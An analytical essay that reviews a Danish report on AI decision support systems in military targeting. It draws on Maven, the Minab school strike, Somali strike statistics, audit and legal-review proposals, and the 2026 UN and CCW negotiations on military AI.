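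By then Maven also included a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir began bringing onto classified networks in late 2024. Officers can ask such a model questions in ordinary language, and it can look for patterns in thousands of detections or suggest courses of action. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists after a strike, all within minutes. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

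These functions make the Danish report's concern about narrowed options more pressing. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath it, but checking why a model ranked one target above another may require opening dozens of sources, which would use up much of the time the model saved.

Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon was about other uses of Claude, namely mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The company refused to drop contract terms that restricted these uses, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The restrictions had not prevented the military from using Claude to support targeting in Iran. This fits the report's complaint that the focus on autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from software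 that advises people.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The New York Times, citing American officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible.

According to Klare's account of Central Command's preliminary assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime".

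The role of AI is much less certain. Klare writes that the school had ended up on an "AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision", but also says it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If so, Maven probably handled the Minab target at some stage. It may have proposed the school, or only displayed a target that a planner had entered years before. No public evidence shows which of these happened, or whether staff without the software would have noticed the mistake.

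If the maps were the cause, more time for approval might not have saved the school. An officer who spent ten minutes checking the target against the same outdated map would have found nothing wrong. The officer needed independent evidence, such as a recent satellite image or a local source. Software might even have helped by flagging that the site no longer looked like a base. The report's focus on the time and attention of the person who approves a strike therefore covers only part of the problem.

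The American military has done little to find out how common such errors were. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after the use of 13,629 munitions. The Intercept (2026) reported that the command had no updates by July, while Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran. In September, critics warned at a hearing in Washington that AI targeting might outpace human verification (Oliverio, 2026). Without investigations, neither the critics nor the Pentagon can calculate an error rate.

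### Early Maven in Somalia and Syria

Somalia offers a longer record. American forces there began to use Maven in December 2017, according to Manson, after its developers had trained models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, which cover alleged American strikes:

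| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, the minimum count for the 153 later strikes would have been about 60 instead of 79. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance. The rounded figures imply about nine such strikes before December 2017 and just over thirty afterwards. A gap that large would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

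The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so Shabibi could not compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. The article contains no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson called the technology critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war.

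Shabibi also concludes, more modestly, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support this, although Maven could have brought a real improvement that the looser rules outweighed. The figures also fit the worry that militaries will use faster targeting to strike more often.

Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is known. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true,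 Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people wrongly judged its occupants to be a threat. Measuring Maven's accuracy would not have revealed that error.

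## The recommendations and what has become of them

Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend that militaries and developers make sure the people who use AI DSS can exercise real judgement, and that states bring these systems into the international talks on military AI.

### Advice for militaries and developers

The advice covers the whole life of a system, from before its design to evaluation after its use. It has four main parts:

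- **Cross-checking.** Users should have enough opportunity to compare an output with other sources. Where targeting is fast and large in scale, they should follow protocols that make them assess both the output and the legal, strategic and humanitarian effects of acting on it.
- **Speed.** The authors think a general limit on the pace of targeting would be difficult and perhaps unrealistic, given current military trends. They insist on limits in particular settings, especially populated urban areas.
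- **Testing and audits.** Developers and users should test the quality of human involvement as well as the software. Testing must continue after deployment because the systems need constant updates, and some faults, such as biased data, may have no technical solution.
- **Guidance and training.** Personnel should learn the typical limits of machines and of people, and the problems that arise when the two work together. Guidance should also cover cases in which the output is right but acting on it would be wrong. Software might, for example, correctly locate an enemy commander who is visiting a crowded hospital.

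The report's recommendations set no minimum standards. They do not specify how long officers must spend on each target, how much opportunity to cross-check is enough, which error rates militaries may accept, or which tasks they should never give to software. A minimum time would be easy to audit, because if officers had to spend at least ten minutes on each target, time-stamped records would reveal any breach.

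The concession on speed is odd given AutoNorms' own theory that military practice can become a norm before anyone debates it. If current trends are a reason not to seek a general limit, then practice has already set the norm. A better reason is that no single limit suits every situation. Troops under fire may need an answer in seconds, but an army planning to bomb an apartment block can usually wait.

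Cross-checking only helps if the other sources are independent, as the Minab strike suggests, but the report does not mention this condition.

Auditing the human role is probably the most useful proposal, because evaluators can measure that role by planting errors in an exercise. Training is easier to document, but its effect on over-reliance is still uncertain, since the experiment with West Point cadets could not isolate that effect.

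In April 2025 Emelia Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made similar proposals in *AI for Military Decision-Making*. They emphasise training and a clear operational scope, meaning the conditions in which users may rely on a system. Scope is easier to check than judgement. For example, an auditor can tell that a program approved for finding tanks in open country should not be used to pick out people in a city.

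### Who would check

The report recommends that developers and users carry out the audits, so they would be assessing themselves. Elsewhere it says that the institutions responsible for upholding the law need to be able to verify how militaries used AI DSS, but it does not explain how those institutions would get access.

Outsiders would find this much harder to verify than limits on weapons. Inspectors can count missile launchers, sometimes from satellite images, but they cannot see from outside where an army has set a threshold or how long an officer looked at a file. An army could also change the threshold an hour after the inspectors left, and it could legitimately refuse to show them the records because these may reveal its intelligence sources.

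Domestic bodies have a better chance. Military inspectors or a parliamentary committee with security clearance could read the records and publish a few figures that wouldn't identify targets, such as the share of recommendations that officers refused and the share of planted errors they caught. But a government would have to want this scrutiny, and the governments that most need it may be the least willing to allow it.

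### Is a human decision enough?

John Tramazzo, whom the report cites, accepts software that nominates targets because staff and commanders "will (and must) always vet and validate targets". On this view, the human decision to strike is already the safeguard and also determines who is responsible.

Nadibaidze and colleagues agree that people remain legally responsible, but argue that their control can still be nominal, especially when the user cannot tell how the system arrived at a recommendation. A signature then shows who approved the strike but not whether that person exercised any judgement. Tramazzo describes a duty, and the testimony about Lavender suggests that officers do not always carry it out.

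Tramazzo's argument is stronger as a point about the law. The cursory checks reported in Gaza probably breached the existing duty of precautions, even without a new rule on AI. But a breach is hard to prove under existing law, because outsiders rarely learn how much checking took place. A duty to keep detailed records would therefore add more than another declaration that humans must remain in control.

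### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Although an AI DSS is not a weapon, Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that it can be part of the means by which a military wages war, and that militaries should therefore review it. They acknowledge that states have no common way of doing these reviews, which makes the duty hard to enforce.

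The ICRC makes the argument more precisely, treating AI DSS built into weapon platforms as means of warfare and those that influence how forces use weapons as methods of warfare. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) report this position but consider the legal status of AI DSS unclear, especially for individual software components. States have yet to address the question systematically.

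Even a settled answer would leave large gaps, because the United States and Israel, which account for two of the Danish report's three cases, have not joined the protocol and so have no treaty obligation under Article 36. But the United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

A review before deployment could also miss the decisions that matter most. Lavender might have passed one if it had been presented as an aid for analysts and set to a strict threshold. The reported problems came when officers lowered the threshold and stopped checking the intelligence. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) calls for continuous legal review of materially modified autonomous weapons. Such reviews would also suit AI DSS, if "modified" includes a new threshold or a shorter human check as well as new code.

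### The choice of forum

The 2024 report recommends that states hold talks to set standards for the human role in decisions on the use of force, above all in populated areas. Its summary suggests pursuing legally binding norms "and/or" a bottom-up process in which the people who build and use the systems develop operational standards. The final chapter states more firmly that bottom-up standards should accompany any top-down rules. The authors want academics, civil society and international organisations to take part, as they do at the REAIM summits.

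The recommendations leave open whether AI decision support systems (AI DSS) should share a forum with autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Blanchard and Bruun examine this question for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and find that both kinds of system change the human role but create risk in different ways. An AWS that misidentifies a target may attack at once, whereas the same mistake by an AI DSS causes harm only if someone acts on it. The legal questions also differ. The user of an AWS makes the legal assessments before activating it and must foresee what it will do afterwards, while the user of an AI DSS must decide how far to rely on it when making those assessments.

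Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction can disappear in practice, because an AI DSS becomes a de facto AWS if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. They point to experimental programmes that connect the software to fire-control systems, so that it can cue a weapon automatically for the user. Automatic cueing leaves a person less time to notice a mistake.

They set out three options:

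| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI DSS to the talks on AWS | Draws on a decade of expertise | Those talks cover a narrower range of uses and mostly avoid questions specific to AI |
| Start a process for AI DSS | Gives room for their particular problems | Takes time and money, and may produce rules that conflict with those for AWS |
| Take no specific approach | Is flexible and covers many uses of military AI | Tends to produce general principles without detailed safeguards |

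Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of the three, and they advise states to consider a dedicated process. The Danish report does not weigh these drawbacks. The SIPRI paper is not fully independent support for the Danish report, because it cites the report, Bode and Nadibaidze commented on its drafts, and Blanchard later worked with them on their next project.

### From recommendations to a toolkit

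That project, AutoPractices, tried to build standards from the bottom up. The European Research Council funded it as a follow-on to AutoNorms, and its main result was *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026). The team gathered advice from 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields through surveys, interviews and workshops, and these participants also reviewed a draft. The resulting toolkit applies to both AWS and AI DSS.

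It defines human agency as three capacities:

1. to understand a system, and reasonably foresee its functions and effects in the relevant context;
2. to deliberate and decide on suitable actions in a timely manner;
3. to act in a way that can affect how the system is used.

This is easier to apply than the 2024 definition because it concerns a person's relationship to a particular system. An officer with 20 seconds and a voice recording can still refuse a target, and so has the third capacity. But the officer can hardly foresee the system's mistakes or deliberate about them, and so largely lacks the first two. In June 2026 Bode used a looser definition, "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes", which the same officer might well meet.

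The toolkit arranges its practices along a nine-stage lifecycle from a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, which sets engineering standards. Its four main lessons are that policymakers, developers and users should set boundaries on a system's use early, keep feedback flowing between the people at different stages, prioritise education and training throughout, and adopt their own strategies for implementing the practices.

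Consider how cross-checking might work for a hypothetical program that flags buildings as possible weapons stores:

| Stage | What cross-checking could require |
|---|---|
| Before development | The military decides that a flag can start an inquiry but never justify a strike without a second, independent source |
| Research and development | Engineers link every flag to the images behind it and show their dates |
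| Procurement | The contract gives the military access to the program's records and a way to report faults |
| Testing | Evaluators plant false flags and measure how many analysts catch in a realistic amount of time |
| Education and training | Analysts practise on typical errors, such as a warehouse that has become a school |
| Political and strategic decisions | Leaders do not demand more targets than the staff can check |
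| Operational command | Commanders assign enough analysts and slow the process when a backlog builds up |
| Tactical use | An analyst finds a recent image, accepts or rejects the flag, and records why |
| Review | Developers study the rejections and the results of strikes, then correct, restrict or retire the program |

Decisions made before the analyst sees a flag largely determine whether the analyst can check it properly. If the engineers discarded the dates of the images, training analysts will not restore them. This is the strongest argument for the lifecycle approach, and it is also a reason to reject the view that the final human decision is enough.

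The toolkit's main weakness is that it records what knowledgeable people consider good practice, which cannot show that the practices reduce mistakes. The participants chose to take part and spoke in a personal capacity, so no military has committed itself to it.

Bode presented two of the practices at the United Nations in Geneva on 16 June 2026. Bode (2026) used AI DSS as the clearest illustration of nominal control and asked for ways to contest outputs, including cross-checks and channels back to the system's developers. Bode also asked for consistent records that pass concerns along the chain of command. Bode said that contesting outputs depends on the organisation being open to feedback. That is a serious limitation, because a commander who wants more targets may not welcome an analyst who keeps rejecting them.

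### What states have agreed

In 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues wrote that the regulatory debates at the United Nations left out AI decision support systems. States now discuss these systems there but have not agreed on any binding rules for them.

| Process | Covers decision support? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Yes, as part of military AI in general | No |
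| REAIM summit, February 2026 | Yes, as part of military AI in general | No |
| Informal exchanges in Geneva, June 2026 | Yes, as a topic of discussion | No |
| GGE on LAWS report, September 2026 | Not if a person must carry out or order the attack | No |
| Review conference on conventional weapons, November 2026 | Same subject as the GGE | No |

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024, weeks after the Danish report came out. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI and asks the Secretary-General to collect views, with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. This partly addressed the report's complaint, but the timing makes it unlikely that the report was the cause. Bode and colleagues responded to the request for views with a submission on AI DSS in April 2025.

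A further resolution in late 2025 led to the three days of exchanges at which Bode spoke. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats these UN discussions as a new forum for governing military AI. The exchanges were informal, however, and had no mandate to negotiate rules.

The REAIM summits have the mix of participants that the report recommended, but their documents are voluntary. At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a declaration on military AI; the United States and China did not.

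The GGE on LAWS has gone into much more detail about a narrower subject. Its mandate, reproduced in a meeting report (United Nations, 2025), was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states could work on the text without agreeing to a treaty. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system in much the same terms as the Danish report, so a program that only recommends targets falls outside that characterisation.

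The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though the title of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) suggests this may have been "Consensus Without Agreement". The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report's elements include a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk across the lifecycle, and measures on responsibility. Bode had earlier said similar provisions in the draft appeared designed to prevent nominal control. Such provisions would address the problem the Danish report describes, but only for weapons that can attack by themselves.

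This gives a military an incentive to require a person to approve each target, even if the person approves everything, because it could then stay outside the text. The chair's explanation of the characterisation, which the United Nations transcribed shortly before the adoption, partly closes this gap. Under that explanation, the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If software connected to a weapon could fire it without approval, adding an approval button would probably not exclude the software. Software with no connection to a weapon would remain outside the text.

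The chair also distinguished weapons that choose among a class of targets from weapons sent against a specific group that personnel "have themselves determined". It is unclear whether a list that software proposed and an officer approved within seconds would count as the officer's own determination. If so, nominal approval of an AI DSS's output could help put the weapon used in the attack outside the text's scope too.

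Türkiye said that the elements created no new obligations, that "control and human judgement" set no legal standard beyond existing IHL, and that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own duties. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted states to choose their own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Horan and colleagues find that the framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop the technology.

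The report then went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the GGE works. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a set of rules. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

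*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and both had been removed by half past three. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding.

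The result makes SIPRI's first option, adding AI DSS to the talks on AWS, look less attractive. The forum could not agree to negotiate on weapons that attack without human intervention, so it is unlikely to address software whose users can say that a person always decides. A separate process could operate without the consensus rule, but the states that use AI DSS most might not join.

The 2024 report's influence on these events is hard to find. Blanchard and Bruun cite the report, as does the toolkit that two of its authors prepared. Bode's statement in Geneva cites only the toolkit, and the GGE chair's presentation mentions neither.
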